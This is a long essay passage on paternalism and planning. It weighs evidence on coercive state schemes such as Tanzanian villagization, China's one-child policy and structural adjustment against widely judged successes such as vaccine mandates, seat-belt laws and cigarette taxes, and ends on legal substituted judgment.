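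Scott argues that the plans failed because every working arrangement depends on habits and improvisations that nobody has written down. He calls this practical know-how *mētis*, a Greek word for knowledge that comes only from experience. Workers who want to pressure an employer can nearly halt production just by following the rulebook exactly. A planner who bans whatever the plan leaves out is likely to ban some of what made the old arrangement work.

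### Villagization in Tanzania

At independence in 1961, about 11 million of Tanzania's 12 million rural people lived in scattered homesteads. Julius Nyerere, the country's first leader, wanted them to live in villages, where the government could provide schools, clinics, clean water and tractors. He called the policy *ujamaa*, roughly "familyhood", and hoped people would farm together. At first he insisted that the villages be voluntary, but few people moved, and in late 1973 he made village living compulsory. An official who ran the campaign in one district said that most Tanzanians were leading a "life of death", so the state had to act as their "father". The World Bank had suggested in a 1961 report that "coercive measures of an appropriate sort" might be needed if persuasion failed.

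Officials told people they would receive famine relief only if they moved peacefully. Militia and soldiers loaded families onto lorries, and in many places burned their houses to stop them going back. In a 1970 rehearsal in the Dodoma region, planning teams had spent one day on each village, and the national campaign gave them even less time. According to Scott, the campaign largely spared some rich, densely settled farming districts. These districts earned foreign currency from exports, and many senior officials came from them.

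Nyerere reported that the number of people living in villages had risen from 2 million in 1973 to 13 million about three years later. This increase overstates how many people moved. *Villagisation and the 1974–6 Economic Crisis in Tanzania* (Briggs 1979) notes that in the Rufiji delta officials created villages by drawing boundaries around people where they already lived. Scott puts the number relocated at 5 million or more, while *Land Reform, Property Rights and Private Investment* (Makamu and Kazianga 2017) puts it at about 11 million. The United Nations University cites local studies in which more than three quarters of the moves covered 10 kilometres or less.

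Moving farmers even a short distance could ruin their farms. Farmers who lived far from their fields could not guard their crops against pests. In the coastal regions, cashew and coconut groves reverted to bush after their owners left. Some farmers had to move from land watered by yearly floods to poor soil on higher ground. Scott reports that roughly 60 percent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent cultivation. Administrators had often chosen sites along main roads, which made the villages easier to supervise.

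Farm advisers also pressed people to plant a single crop in straight rows. Many farmers mixed crops in one field, and evidence was growing that some mixtures produced more and were better for the soil, but a single-crop field was much easier to inspect. The government judged officials by how many villages they created, so moving a few truckloads of angry people to a site marked with stakes counted as a success. In one case, officials wanted a house taken down and rebuilt about fifty feet away to put it on the surveyor's line.

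Tanzania exported maize in 1970 but imported 300,000 tons in 1974, according to figures from the political scientist Mahmood Mamdani in African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020). Villagization probably made the shortage considerably worse, but it cannot have caused all of it, because heavy food imports began in 1973, before most of the forced moves. The Citizen's *Tanzania in the 1970s* cites other possible causes, including a severe drought in 1973 and 1974 and turmoil in the world economy.

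The long-term results are more mixed. Makamu and Kazianga compared farms surveyed between 2008 and 2012 in villages formed in the campaign with farms elsewhere, and found no substantial difference in yields. Landowners in the campaign villages were about 10 percentage points more likely to be able to sell their land or borrow against it, and women there had somewhat stronger land rights. Officials had not chosen the villages at random, so other differences may explain part of this. Greco (2016), in *Village land politics and the legacy of ujamaa*, credits the policy with leaving village assemblies in which every adult resident can take part, although central government often ignores them.

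The new villages also gave the state more influence over children. Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues (2025), in *State Building in a Diverse Society*, compared people who were of primary school age during the campaign with slightly older and younger people, across districts with different levels of villagization. Those who had been at school in heavily villagized districts later identified more with the nation and less with their ethnic group. They also trusted the state more, approved more of one-party rule and demanded less democratic accountability. Carlitz and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to a new political curriculum.

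Tanzania had a voluntary alternative. From 1960 young activists in the remote Songea district set up communal villages, which eventually formed an association of fifteen. Neighbouring villages envied their school and milling co-operative, and Nyerere sent visitors to see them. When officials ordered every family to grow an acre of tobacco, which the villagers thought unprofitable, they protested. The ruling party banned the association and took its property because the villagers would not take orders. Outside patrons had helped the villages, which may not have been able to support themselves indefinitely, but they were the most promising version of the party's own policy.

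### Is planning the problem?

Paul Seabright, reviewing Scott's book in the London Review of Books in 1999, complained that people enjoy stories about experts failing and that Scott had collected such stories. Scientific farming has harmed the environment, but it has also fed far more people. Modern hygiene and public health have greatly reduced infant deaths by displacing folk practices such as cutting umbilical cords with rusty sickles. Seabright thought it absurd to treat such programmes and Soviet collectivisation as failures of the same kind. Scott says he is not against all planning, but he spends little time on plans that worked, so his book can help explain how a scheme went wrong but not how often such schemes fail.

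*A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* argues that authoritarian rule caused the damage in Scott's cases, and compares his list of causes to blaming a wildfire on dry brush, drought, wind and an arsonist. Scott would agree that simplification and faith in science are not lethal without coercion. But coercion alone doesn't explain why Tanzanian officials, who were trying to raise output, put villages on dry land. They had no good way to learn what the farmers knew.

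The economist Brad DeLong notes in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999) that Friedrich Hayek had made that point decades before Scott, who barely acknowledged him. The anthropologist Tania Li objects in *Beyond “the State” and Failed Schemes* (2005) that Scott concentrates too much on the state, since scientists, reformers and aid agencies also try to improve people's lives. She also asks what such schemes do, whether or not they fail. In Tanzania, one effect was to extend officials' control over the countryside, even when the schemes produced little food.

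### China's one-child policy

China's one-child policy relied on an even simpler picture of society. In the late 1970s Song Jian, an expert on missile guidance, adapted the mathematics of control systems to population. According to the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh's *Just One Child* (2008), his team projected that China would have more than 4 billion people by 2080 if women continued to have three children each. The team put the ideal population at 700 million or less. Its model treated the birth rate as something the state could set and left out how couples might respond, for instance by hiding births or aborting girls, and who would look after parents with only one child.

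China's leadership adopted the one-child policy in 1980, presenting it as a sacrifice that would make everyone more prosperous. In 1983, the harshest year, doctors sterilised more than 20 million people and performed about 14 million abortions, many on women who had little or no choice. From 1984 many provinces let rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. By the mid-2000s about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with the normal 106 or so.

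China's government credits its birth controls with preventing 400 million births. The demographers Wang Feng, Yong Cai and Baochang Gu objected in 2013 that fertility had already fallen from 5.8 births per woman in 1970 to about 2.8 in 1979, and that it later fell in similar countries with no such policy. Daniel Goodkind replied in 2017 that China would have had about 520 million more people by 2015 if it had followed the path of the countries they had chosen for comparison. When he used Vietnam, which had a two-child policy, his estimate was 360 million more. But Goodkind's estimates cover all of China's birth restrictions since the early 1970s, so they do not isolate the effect of the one-child rule.

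A local experiment suggests that a milder rule could have achieved much the same. From 1985 the government let couples in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province, have two children if they married late and spaced the births. By 2000 Yicheng's population had grown more slowly than China's. One county is weak evidence about a whole country, but the government had this result for years and kept the stricter rule elsewhere. It allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021. Births nevertheless fell from nearly 18 million in 2016 to about 9 million in 2023, and in 2025 the government began paying parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three.

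### Loans with conditions

Foreign lenders could also change how people lived without using soldiers. The World Bank made its first structural adjustment loan in 1980, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) attached similar conditions to its own lending. After the debt crisis of 1982, many governments had almost no one else to borrow from. The lenders paid out these loans in instalments, releasing the next one only when the government had made agreed changes. These typically included cutting the budget deficit, devaluing the currency, ending subsidies and price controls, lowering tariffs and selling state companies.

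Governments signed these agreements, and some finance ministers wanted the reforms anyway. But a government that could not pay for imported fuel was in a poor position to refuse, and its citizens had even less say. In *Free Markets and Food Riots* (1994), John Walton and David Seddon counted 146 protests against such austerity in 39 countries between 1976 and 1992.

Some of the conditions, though, undid earlier overrides. Many African governments had made farmers sell their crops to state marketing boards at low prices. Uganda ended its coffee board's monopoly in the early 1990s, and farmers began to receive a much larger share of the export price. The share of Ugandans living in poverty fell from 56 percent in 1992 to 34 percent in 2000, although high world coffee prices in the mid-1990s helped.

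In *What Did Structural Adjustment Adjust?* (2005), William Easterly, a former World Bank economist, examined the 20 countries that received the most adjustment loans between 1980 and 1999. He found that none of them had achieved both reasonable growth and an end to severe policy problems such as high inflation or a badly overvalued currency. Income per person shrank by about 2 percent a year in Zambia, which received 18 loans, and grew by about 2 percent a year in Uganda, which received 20. Easterly tried to correct for countries borrowing when they are already in trouble, and still found no clear benefit from the loans.

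His choice of countries makes the loans look worse than they were, because a country whose first loan worked might not have needed twenty. But the repeated loans also show that lenders kept approving similar loans to governments that had not carried out the previous conditions or had not benefited from them.

Later research is more favourable to the policies. In *In Search of Reforms for Growth* (2019), Easterly reported that extreme inflation and similar problems had become much rarer since the 1990s and that growth had recovered in Africa and Latin America. He concluded that he and others had been too pessimistic about reform. Kevin Grier and Robin Grier (2021) studied 49 cases of large, lasting market reforms and estimated that they left countries about 16 percent richer after ten years. Both studies measure reforms whether or not they were required, so they do not show that requiring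 reforms helps. Adam Przeworski and James Vreeland estimated in 2000 that taking part in an IMF programme itself reduced growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year.

The effects on poor people also varied. Easterly found in 2001 that under adjustment programmes the poor gained less from economic growth but lost less in recessions. Timon Forster and colleagues (2020) studied 137 developing countries and concluded that the programmes reduced access to health care and raised deaths among newborns. Such estimates depend on how well researchers separate the effects of the programmes from those of the crises that led to them. The harm from charging fees is easier to see. Lenders had encouraged governments to charge for schools and clinics. When Uganda abolished primary school fees in 1997, enrolment rose from about 3 million to more than 5 million in a year. Evidently, many parents had wanted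 to send their children to school but could not afford it.

### Shock therapy

Communist countries that turned to markets around 1990 also had to decide how much pain to impose and how quickly. Advocates of shock therapy wanted to free prices, open trade and stabilise the currency almost at once. They feared that slower reform would give officials and factory managers time to block it.

Poland freed most prices in January 1990. Output fell sharply for two years, then recovered, and passed its 1989 level in 1996. Russia freed most prices in January 1992. Prices rose about 26-fold that year, destroying people's savings, and by 1998 the economy had shrunk by roughly 40 percent. China reformed gradually from 1978. It let state factories sell whatever they produced beyond their quotas at market prices, and tried many changes in a few places before extending them. Its economy grew by nearly 10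 percent a year.

Poland also moved quickly, so these results don't show that speed was the mistake. Russia differed mainly in that it gave away or sold most of its large companies within a few years, often to their own managers, before it had courts or regulators able to restrain the new owners. Poland privatised its large companies more slowly. Russia's central bank also kept printing money, so the country had the pain of freed prices without a stable currency. China had an easier start in some respects. Most Chinese workers were farmers who could move into new businesses, while most Russians already worked for the state, often in factories that nobody would have built in a market economy. Russia had also just lost the Soviet Union's internal trade.

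Polish voters could correct their reformers. In 1993 they elected a government led by former Communists, which softened some policies but kept the market economy. Russian voters were less consistent. In an April 1993 referendum, 53 percent approved of the government's economic and social policies, despite the inflation. That autumn President Boris Yeltsin dissolved the parliament that opposed him and had tanks shell its building. In December's elections a nationalist party won the most party-list votes, but Yeltsin continued much of the privatisation programme by decree.

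Russian men's life expectancy fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994. In *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* (2009), David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee compared post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They defined mass privatisation as transferring at least a quarter of large state companies to private owners within two years, through vouchers and giveaways. They estimated that it raised death rates among working-age men by about 13 percent. They suggested that job losses were an important reason, since Soviet workers often got health care and other support from their employer.

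John Earle and Scott Gehlbach replied in 2010 that this result depended on how the researchers had set up their calculation. It disappeared when Earle and Gehlbach recalculated which countries had privatised en masse, allowed a short delay before the policy could affect deaths, or accounted for the trend already under way in each country. They also compared regions within Russia and found no sign that deaths rose more in the early 1990s in regions that privatised more.

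Later researchers compared individual towns. Aytalina Azarova and colleagues (2017) asked people in Russian towns dominated by one or a few employers about their relatives' lives and deaths. Working-age men were about 13 percent more likely to die in towns that had privatised quickly than in those that had privatised slowly. This is better evidence than a comparison of whole countries, although towns whose factories found buyers quickly may have differed from the others in other ways.

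Alcohol also explains part of the crisis. Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller argued in 2013 that Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking, which began in 1985, had postponed many deaths until after it ended. Rapid privatisation probably killed some men, but it cannot account for most of the deaths.

### What World Bank staff thought the poor believed

For its *World Development Report 2015*, the World Bank tested how well its staff understood poor people. It asked employees to predict how people in Jakarta, Nairobi and Lima would answer certain questions, then put those questions to residents. In Nairobi, 42 percent of staff predicted that most poor residents would say vaccines are dangerous because they can make people sterile. Only 11 percent of the poor residents surveyed said so, far below the majority those staff had expected. Kenya's vaccination rate was already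 above 80 percent.

Staff made a similar mistake about how much control poor people felt they had. The survey asked people whether they thought their future depended mostly on themselves, and whether they felt helpless in dealing with life's problems. The poorest third of residents answered much as richer people in the same city did, but staff had expected them to feel much less in control, and much more helpless, than richer residents or the staff themselves. These answers do not show how much control people really had, but someone who assumes that the poor feel helpless will find it easier to justify deciding for them.

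Experience did not seem to help. Employees in country offices predicted no better than those at headquarters, and those who worked directly on poverty predicted no better than those who did not. A planner can live in Nairobi for years and still use different schools and hospitals from the poor and talk mostly to other professionals.

The World Bank also tested how its staff reasoned. It showed some employees figures about a skin cream and others the same figures labelled as results on minimum wages and poverty. The second group interpreted the numbers less accurately. Employees who favoured more equal incomes made more mistakes when the figures showed minimum wages increasing poverty. In another test, staff imagined managing a $500 million forest programme that a new dam project had made pointless. They were more willing to spend the rest of the budget when told that more of it had already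 been spent, and they expected their colleagues to be even more willing.

Nairobi residents were more consistent than the professionals on one question. The professionals were less willing to drive 45 minutes to save $50 on an expensive watch than to save the same amount on a cheap one. Residents at every income level, asked a similar question about a phone, gave much the same answer whatever the phone cost.

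The survey tested the kind of knowledge that planners need to say what poor people would want if they were better informed. Poor people may still be wrong about some things that affect them. A doctor can misjudge what patients believe about vaccines and still be right that vaccines work.

### What poor people do with cash

Giving people money without conditions is a fairly direct test of whether planners need to choose for them. Many officials have preferred to hand out food, livestock or training, partly because they feared people would waste cash on drink. David Evans and Anna Popova, in *Cash Transfers and Temptation Goods* (2017), reviewed 19 studies from Latin America, Africa and Asia that measured the effect of cash on spending on alcohol, tobacco and similar goods. Almost all found no significant change or a fall. The two that found a significant rise were not experiments, and the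 rise was small.

Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro (2016) studied cash transfers from the charity GiveDirectly to randomly chosen households in western Kenya. Recipients spent more on food, bought livestock and replaced thatched roofs with metal ones, which last longer and need less repair. They did not spend more on alcohol or tobacco. In a later, larger experiment there, GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,000 households. Michael Walker and colleagues (2025) found that deaths before the age of one fell by nearly half, partly because women could afford to give birth in hospital and to rest from hard work late in pregnancy.

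The effects of cash do not always last. Christopher Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez followed young Ugandans who had received grants to start a trade. After four years they earned 38 percent more than similar people without grants, but after nine years the others had caught up. Cash grants also don't provide a clinic where there isn't one. In Rwanda, Craig McIntosh and Andrew Zeitlin compared a child nutrition programme with cash transfers that cost the donor the same amount. Neither improved children's growth within a year, but the cash helped families pay off debts and buy productive assets. A much larger transfer did improve children's growth.

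Planners sometimes know things that poor people would benefit from acting on. Insecticide-treated bed nets prevent malaria, but Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas found in 2010 that when Kenyan clinics charged pregnant women 60 cents for a net instead of giving it away, the share who took one fell by about 60 percentage points. Women who got free nets were as likely to use them as those who had paid. The clinics could therefore protect many more women by giving nets away, and any woman could still refuse one.

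## Which overrides are widely judged to have worked?

Governments have required vaccines and seat belts and restricted cigarettes, and most researchers who study these policies think they have saved many lives. They are the best evidence that overriding people can work. But some of them are weaker evidence about paternalism than they seem, because the law mainly protected people other than those it compelled.

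### Compulsory vaccination

Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people who caught it. In 1853 Parliament required parents in England and Wales to have their infants vaccinated. *Rise and Growth of Vaccination Law* (Stephens, 1903) lists several countries that had done so decades earlier, starting with Bavaria in 1807. British parents who refused faced fines, and from 1867 courts could fine them repeatedly over the same child. Some who could not pay lost their furniture or went to prison.

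The law requiring smallpox vaccination probably prevented many deaths, especially among young children, but some of the objections to it were sound. Vaccinators usually took fluid from a blister on one child's arm and scratched it into another's, which occasionally passed on syphilis. In Leicester, where opposition was strongest, tens of thousands of people marched against the law in 1885. The town's health officers relied instead on finding each case quickly, isolating the patient and quarantining the household. In the epidemic of 1892 and 1893, only about 20 people in Leicester died of smallpox.

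In 1898 Parliament exempted parents from compulsory vaccination if they could satisfy magistrates that they sincerely believed it would harm their child. The same law phased out arm-to-arm vaccination and, according to *Origin of “Conscientious Objection” in Health Care*, was the first use of the term "conscientious objector" in medicine. Magistrates had issued more than 200,000 exemption certificates by the end of the year. *The Government and Vaccination* reported in February 1899 that the minister responsible had told the House of Commons the clause had mattered less than people supposed, because vaccination had been declining for years. From 1907 parents only had to make a formal declaration.

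A Cynical Observer (1913), in *The British Attitude Towards Vaccination Laws*, called it "ludicrously illogical" to make vaccination compulsory and excuse any parent who objected, but the policy seems to have worked. By the 1920s fewer than half of infants were getting the vaccine, yet smallpox never again killed people on the scale of the 1902 epidemic, partly because the strain that circulated later was much milder. Compulsion did the most good when officials had few other ways to stop an outbreak.

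Most of this was not strictly paternalism. An infant cannot choose, and an unvaccinated child can infect the neighbours, so even Mill's principle leaves room for such a law. The American courts reasoned similarly about adults. In 1902 Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered its residents to get vaccinated during an outbreak. A pastor named Henning Jacobson refused, saying that a childhood vaccination had made him seriously ill, and a court fined him five dollars. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the Supreme Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two, because a community may protect itself against an epidemic. The justices suggested that they might decide differently about an adult whom the vaccine would seriously harm. But in *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Court relied on *Jacobson* to justify an override that had little in common with vaccination, when it allowed Virginia to sterilise a young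 woman whom officials had labelled feeble-minded.

### Did smallpox eradication need force?

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against the disease in 1967, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. By then campaign workers had stopped trying to vaccinate everybody and instead searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. This took far fewer vaccinations, but each refusal near a case mattered more.

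The historian Paul Greenough describes how American epidemiologists working for the WHO in India and Bangladesh between 1973 and 1975 bullied local health officials and sometimes used force on villagers. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* cites a 1975 case in Bihar in which health officials and police broke into a tribal family's house at night, overpowered the husband and vaccinated the family. An epidemiologist who had worked in Bangladesh recalled vaccinators pulling women and children out from under beds.

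The vaccination teams had reason to feel desperate. India recorded about 188,000 smallpox cases and 31,000 deaths in 1974, and one missed outbreak could reinfect districts that had cleared the disease. India had its last case in May 1975. Forced vaccination probably ended some outbreaks sooner, but it was meant to stop transmission, so it was only partly for the good of the people held down.

It is much less likely that eradication depended on force. Nepali Times notes that coerced vaccination was uncommon in South Asia and elsewhere, and Brazil and Indonesia had already eliminated the disease. According to *Multifaceted contributions*, the campaign in India also relied on careful engagement with communities and on temporary workers hired from them. It paid people who reported cases. Some apparent resistance had simple causes. In Nepal, vaccinators often came when working people could not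 attend, and officials then called those who hesitated superstitious. Greenough thought the rough treatment might have made people more hostile to later vaccination campaigns. Nobody has measured that effect, but it counts as a possible harm of the campaign, even though eradication was one of the greatest successes in medicine.

### American school mandates in 2026

American states enforce vaccination mostly by requiring it for school. After large measles outbreaks in Alaska in 1976 and Los Angeles in 1977, officials tightened measles requirements for schoolchildren there, and measles declined. KFF's *State and Local Policies on School Vaccine Requirements* (2026) describes how other states followed. By the 1981–82 school year, at least 96 percent of children starting school had received their measles, polio and diphtheria-tetanus-pertussis vaccines.

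All 50 states still require these vaccines, along with those for mumps, rubella and chickenpox. All exempt children for medical reasons, and 45 also allow religious or personal objections. Since 2025, at least nine states have made these exemptions easier to get. Exemptions rose from 3.6 to 4.2 percent of kindergartners in one year, according to Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026), while measles cases reached their highest level in more than three decades. Georgetown CCF's *New CDC data shows increase in vaccine exemptions and less vaccine coverage* (2026) reports that measles coverage fell from 95.2 percent in 2019–20 to 92.4 percent, below the roughly 95 percent needed to stop the disease spreading in a community. Medical exemptions did not increase over that period.

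Florida may go further. *Florida seeks to repeal four vaccines from school entry requirements* (Sheridan, 2026) reports that the state's health department has proposed dropping the requirements for hepatitis B, chickenpox, pneumococcal disease and Hib, a bacterium that can cause meningitis. A group of family physicians has challenged the proposal, and a hearing is due on 14–18 December 2026. The federal courts continue to side with the states. West Virginia Public Broadcasting reported in *Supreme Court Rules Against Parent Challenging State Vaccine Laws On Religious Grounds* (2026) that on 3 December the Court refused a Maine father's request for a religious exemption for his son, although two justices would have granted it.

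Protecting classmates does not justify every required vaccine equally well. Tetanus comes from soil and does not spread between people, so that requirement is purely for the child's own good, against the wishes of some parents.

### Seat belts and helmets

Seat-belt laws are closer to real paternalism, because a belt mainly protects the adult who wears it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safety rules might achieve little, because drivers who feel safer drive less carefully. If he was right, belts would save drivers but lead to more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists.

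In 2003 Cohen and Einav tested this in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, using data from every American state between 1983 and 1997. Nearly all the states adopted belt laws during those years, but at different times, so they could compare changes in states with new laws to changes elsewhere. People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, which can make belts look useless or even harmful, so Cohen and Einav used only the changes in belt use that the laws caused.

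Seat belt use reduced deaths among people in cars and had no clear effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt raised belt use by about 22 percentage points, twice as much as laws that police could enforce only after stopping the driver for something else. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the 5,536 the government had expected. One possible reason is that cautious people, who were less likely to crash anyway, tend to obey first.

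Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. The stricter laws cut deaths among people in cars by 5 to 9 percent, while the effect of the weaker laws depended on the method. A few of their calculations showed more deaths among people outside cars, so Peltzman may have been right about some drivers, but the effect is too inconsistent to cast much doubt on the benefit.

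Motorcycle helmet laws are an even purer case of paternalism, since a rider's helmet protects almost nobody else. In the late 1970s, after Congress stopped penalising states without such laws, more than half the states repealed or weakened theirs. Thomas Dee estimated in 2009 that helmet laws reduced motorcyclists' deaths by 27 percent. He also compared people who crashed on the same motorcycle when only one of the two had worn a helmet, which holds the speed, the road and the collision constant. This comparison suggested that a helmet cuts the risk of death by about a third.

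Defenders of helmet laws have often argued that the laws protect people other than the rider. In 1972 a federal court in Massachusetts upheld one partly because the public pays to pick up injured riders and treat them. That reasoning would also justify restricting mountaineering and rich food. It is more honest to admit that the law overrides some competent adults who know the risk, and to argue that the lives saved justify a small inconvenience. Death statistics don't measure the loss to riders who really prefer to ride without a helmet.

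### Do cigarette taxes serve smokers' own goals?

Smoking harms bystanders, but Gruber and Mullainathan note in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (2002) that most estimates of the cost to other people were well below what American smokers already paid in tax. The case for higher taxes therefore has to rest largely on the smokers' own good. A 10 percent price increase cuts smoking by roughly 5 percent, but we can't tell from that whether the smokers are better off.

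According to one economic theory, a cigarette tax cannot make smokers happier. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modelled addicts as people who weigh the pleasure of smoking against all its later harms, including addiction itself, and choose what they think best. In this model, a tax only makes smoking more expensive. If smoking less would make smokers happier, they could have done it without the tax.

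The rival theory is that people are impatient about the present but patient about the future. Suppose a smoker counts everything that happens later at half its value. A cigarette tomorrow would give her pleasure worth 6 and do her harm worth 10 the day after. Today she halves both, so she compares 3 with 5 and plans not to smoke. Tomorrow the pleasure is immediate, so she halves only the harm, compares 6 with 5, and smokes. A tax that costs her 2 changes this to 4 against 5, so she doesn't smoke. She may welcome the tax in advance because it helps her stick to her plan.

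Many smokers seem to want such help. Gruber and Mullainathan cite surveys in which eight in ten American smokers said they would like to quit. Among high-school seniors who smoked, 56 percent expected to quit within five years, but only 31 percent of those who expected to quit had done so by then.

To find out whether taxes made smokers happier, the two economists combined tax records with national surveys in the United States from 1973 to 1998 and in Canada from 1985 to 1998. They used traits such as age, income and education to predict who was likely to smoke, rather than following people who smoked, because taxes change who smokes and people who quit because of a tax may be the ones who gained most. They checked whether likely smokers became happier, relative to unlikely smokers in the same place, when a state or province raised its tax.

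Smokers became happier after cigarette taxes rose in both countries. In the United States, a tax increase of 10 cents a pack reduced the share of likely smokers who said they were unhappy by about 1.5 percentage points. Taxes on beer and petrol had no such effect, so public spending paid for by the cigarette tax probably doesn't explain it. The result suggests that the tax helped smokers achieve their own goals rather than imposing new ones. But it also implies that a 50-cent tax would reduce unhappiness as much as moving from the poorest quarter of the population to the richest, which is hard to believe.

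A later study, *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction* (Odermatt and Stutzer, 2015), found the opposite. Using data from 40 European countries and regions between 1990 and 2011, it found that higher prices made likely smokers less satisfied with their lives, but smoking bans made smokers who wanted to quit more satisfied. Tobacco taxes clearly improve health, but it is therefore unclear whether they make the average smoker happier. They probably help people who want to quit and can, and hurt those who go on smoking and pay more, many of whom are poor.

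### Fluoride in drinking water

In 1945 Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first city to add fluoride to its water to prevent tooth decay. Tooth decay among children there fell by more than half over the following years, and many American cities copied it. Because tooth decay is not contagious, fluoridation is paternalistic toward adults. People cannot easily refuse it because everybody drinks from the same supply.

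The benefit of fluoridation has shrunk since fluoride toothpaste became common in the 1970s. A 2024 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, estimated from studies since 1975 that fluoridation prevented decay in only about one baby tooth for every four children, though the estimate was uncertain. Evidence from Calgary is more favourable. The city stopped adding fluoride in 2011, and about seven years later 65 percent of its second-grade pupils had decay in their baby teeth, compared with 55 percent in Edmonton, which had kept fluoride. Calgary's voters chose to bring it back in 2021.

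Meanwhile researchers had begun to suspect that fluoride might lower children's IQs, a harm nobody had considered in 1945. In August 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded, with moderate confidence, that children exposed to more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre of water have lower IQs. American water systems aim for 0.7 milligrams, and the reviewers had too little evidence to tell whether that level affects IQ. Most of the studies came from places with naturally high fluoride, such as parts of China, and many were of poor quality. In September a federal judge ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to address the risk. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025.

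The evidence at American fluoride levels is more reassuring. John Robert Warren and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans who grew up with the recommended amount of fluoride did slightly better on school tests than those who grew up with less, though the researchers had to infer exposure from where people lived. Fluoridation was probably a good policy in 1945 and may still be one in places where many children do not brush their teeth. But where the benefit is now small, even a modest chance of harm could outweigh it, and people who would rather avoid that chance cannot easily do so.

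### East Asia's developmental states

A developmental state tries to make a poor country rich quickly by steering investment into industries it has chosen. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore are the best examples, and the strongest case for overriding people's wishes across a whole society. Between 1960 and 1990, income per person grew six- or sevenfold in all three, and life expectancy in South Korea rose from about 55 to 72.

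General Park Chung Hee, who seized power in South Korea in 1961, argued that hungry people needed food before democracy. His government controlled the banks, restricted imports of consumer goods and kept unions weak. It also pressed farmers to plant a high-yielding rice called Tongil, and in some places officials destroyed seedbeds of other varieties. Tongil made the country self-sufficient in rice for a few years, but many people disliked the taste, and a cold summer in 1980 ruined much of the crop.

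Singapore's government forced landowners to sell cheaply and moved villagers into public flats. By 1984 workers and their employers had to pay the equivalent of half of wages into savings accounts that the state controlled. The prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, was unusually open about overriding people's wishes. He said in the 1980s, "We decide what is right. Never mind what the people think." Voters still had a little influence. After the government offered graduate mothers priority in choosing schools for their children, the ruling party's vote share fell by about 13 percentage points in the 1984 election, and it dropped the scheme.

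The repression was severe, above all in Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan's Nationalist government killed thousands of people after an uprising in 1947, then ruled by martial law until 1987 and imprisoned or executed thousands more. In South Korea, Park's government hanged eight men in 1975, less than a day after their final appeal failed, and a court cleared them in 2007. Troops under Park's successor killed well over a hundred civilians in Gwangju in 1980. Singapore held the opposition politician Chia Thye Poh without trial for more than 22 years.

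Some of the policies that helped most were not paternalistic. Around 1950, both South Korea and Taiwan transferred land from landlords to the tenants who farmed it. This overrode the landlords for the benefit of tenants who wanted the land. Many writers treat these reforms as the foundation of later growth, since they gave farmers a reason to invest and left incomes fairly equal. More recently, Oliver Kim and Jen-Kuan Wang have found that the reform explains only a small part of the rise in Taiwan's rice yields.

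The United States also helped both countries because they were allies against Communism. Its aid paid for most of South Korea's imports in the 1950s, and it opened its market to goods from both. But growth sped up only as the aid declined, and other countries received large sums but grew more slowly.

The economist Alice Amsden put more weight on how Park's government treated business. It gave cheap loans to firms that met export targets and withdrew support from those that did not. Foreign customers had no reason to please Korean officials, so export sales were a far more reliable measure of success than the harvest reports of China's Great Leap Forward. Nathan Lane has since found that the heavy industries Park favoured from 1973 grew faster than others and kept their advantage after the support ended. This is good evidence that planners can sometimes pick industries well, but it concerns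 the state's treatment of firms and does not show that the state needed to jail students or break unions.

Repression may have helped growth. Its defenders argue that free unions would have pushed up wages and scared off investors, and that elected politicians would have spent the money on voters instead of factories. But Japan grew by nearly 10 percent a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s with free elections and legal unions. Hong Kong, which also lacked democracy, grew about as fast as the other three with much less industrial planning. In 1987 mass protests forced South Korea's rulers to accept free presidential elections, and unions won large pay rises over the next few years. The economy still grew by about 8 percent a year until the Asian financial crisis of 1997, although by then the country was much richer and better educated than when Park took power.

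## How does the law decide for people who cannot?

Most of the people described so far could say what they wanted, and officials, parties or doctors overruled them. Other people cannot make a particular decision because of a coma, dementia, a brain injury or a severe learning disability, so someone has to make it for them. In the Middle Ages, English kings took charge of the property of "idiots" and "lunatics". The guardianship law that grew out of this power is the longest-running attempt to regulate how people decide what another person would want.

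### Substituted judgment

Substituted judgment means deciding for an incapacitated person as that person would have decided. English courts first applied it to money. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), relatives of a rich man named Hinde, who had become insane, asked for an allowance from his estate. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Eldon, held that they had no right to one, but that the court would not refuse to do "that which it is probable the Lunatic himself would have done". He reasoned that a rich man would not want his close relations to disgrace him by becoming beggars. Eldon was guessing what wealthy men generally want, not making a finding about Hinde.

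American courts later applied the idea to life support. Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 21, stopped breathing in 1975 and suffered permanent brain damage. Her father asked for the power to have doctors switch off her ventilator. In *In re Quinlan* (1976), the New Jersey Supreme Court let her family judge whether she would have wanted this, provided that her doctors and a hospital committee agreed she had no reasonable chance of regaining consciousness. The court gave no weight to remarks she had made to friends, which it considered too remote and impersonal. She breathed unaided after doctors removed the ventilator, and she lived until 1985.

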